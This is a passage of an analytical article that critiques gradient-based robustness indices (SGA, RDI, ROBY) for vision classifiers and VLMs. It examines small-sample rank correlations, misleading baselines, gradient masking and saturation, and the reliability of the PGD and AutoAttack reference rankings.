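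Scoring all 14 ℓ∞ classifiers with SGA took 18 seconds on one graphics card, while AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours for one of them. Much of this gap comes from the number of images, which was ten per model for SGA and 1,000 for AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that ten probes reverse the true SGA order of two models, but the bound is loose. If scores range from 0 to 1 and two models differ by 0.1 on average, the bound is 95%, and lowering it to 5% would take about 600 probes. The bound also assumes that settings are fixed in advance, which is true only of the transfer protocol.

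### What agreement over a few models can show

RDI's perfect rankings are unlikely to be coincidences, because six models have 720 possible orders and a random index would match the right one only about 0.1% of the time. RDI may still not rank other models correctly. ROBY ranked ten networks perfectly, which had a less than one in three million probability of happening by chance, and then failed on the next set. The networks in each test shared a training method, so the result may depend on that method.

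Imperfect correlations are also imprecise when measured over only a few models. If ten models were a random sample, a measured correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95.

Mixing robust and undefended models makes a high correlation much easier to get. Suppose an index is tested on four of each. Within each group, it puts the models in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, which has a rank correlation of zero with the correct order, but it scores every robust model above every undefended one. Over all eight models, its rank correlation is 0.76 and it orders 79% of pairs correctly, yet it is useless for choosing between two robust models, which is usually the harder and more important choice.

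Each of the four SGA groups contains one undefended model. An index that ranked this model last and the others at random would order 57% to 58% of pairs the same way as PGD for the classifiers, 64% for the VLMs and 70% for the LVLMs. Uncalibrated SGA matches PGD on 73% of the LVLM pairs, only slightly more than this baseline.

The ℓ2 group is easy for another reason. Apart from the undefended model, it consists of three architectures, each adversarially trained at four perturbation sizes. PGD ranks all the models trained at size 1 first, then those trained at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. An index that detected only the training size would be right about 92% of the time, including the times it was right by chance within each size. SGA's 96% shows that it can detect large differences in robustness (robust accuracy ranges from 75% to 0%), but not that it can separate similarly robust models.

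A correlation can also depend on the perturbation size used for the reference. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision models' robust accuracy with their scores on benchmarks of similarity to human brains and behaviour, and some correlations changed considerably as the perturbations grew. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at medium and large perturbation sizes.

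### When the index and the attack fail together

An index that agrees perfectly with an attack ranks models exactly as well as the attack does. If the attack ranks some models wrongly, the index scores higher for repeating those mistakes. None of the three papers used exact distances or certified bounds, which could have exposed such mistakes.

Saturation can make both RDI and a gradient-based attack overstate a network's robustness. Suppose a network has one feature s and predicts A when s is positive and B when it is negative. Two A inputs have s = 0.1 and 0.4, and two B inputs have s = −0.1 and −0.4. IntraD is 0.15 and InterD is 0.25, so RDI is 0.4. Now replace the feature with a sigmoid of 10,000s and move the threshold to 0.5. Every input keeps its predicted label, and Δmin doesn't change. But in single precision the four features become exactly 1, 1, 0 and 0, so RDI rises to 1. The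 computed gradient is zero at all four inputs, so an attack that starts at any of them and follows the gradient fails. The network would appear far more robust than before on both measures, and their agreement would look like good evidence for RDI.

SGA can fail in a similar way when it compares edge maps with SSIM. If masking makes every gradient entry zero, the gradient's edge map is blank, and SSIM gives the maximum score to any window where both maps are blank. If half the windows in the probe contain no edges, the masked model scores about 0.5, while a model whose gradient has edges scattered across every window scores close to 0. The Dice coefficient would give the masked model 0, the lowest possible score, but the transfer settings for the ℓ∞ groups use SSIM. Wang and colleagues tested adversarially trained and undefended models but no model with deliberately masked gradients.

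The LVLM reference may be unreliable. The undefended CLIP image encoder had 0% robust accuracy as a classifier, but an LVLM built on the same encoder still had 57.6% under PGD at the same perturbation size. Part of the difference could be real, since some questions can be answered without looking closely at the image, but a weak attack would also make the LVLM's accuracy look higher. Adjacent scores among the four defended LVLMs differed by only about two percentage points, not much more than the sampling error for 686 questions.

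Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PGD and AutoAttack aren't a ground truth. They tested the ℓ∞ classifiers with both attacks, which ranked only three of 91 pairs differently. This agreement is reassuring for these classifiers, although related attacks can share the same errors. Attack rankings aren't always this stable. On five ImageNet models, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.6 between RobustBench and AutoAttack run on generated images.

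Wang and colleagues also argue that robustness is more than accuracy under a particular attack, and that SGA may measure something that attacks miss. Their main example is a VLM called ViT-L-14_TeCoA4, which PGD ranks first of seven and uncalibrated SGA usually ranks fifth. Moving this one model to fifth place in the reference ranking would raise SGA's agreement with it from 80% to 97% on CelebA-HQ probes. Changing the reference to fit the score can't show which ranking is right, but a stronger attack might. PGD leaves the model with 30.4% robust accuracy, and the model that would be just above it in the altered ranking has at most 8.4%. If SGA's placement is correct at this perturbation size, PGD must have missed adversarial examples for at least another 22% of the images.
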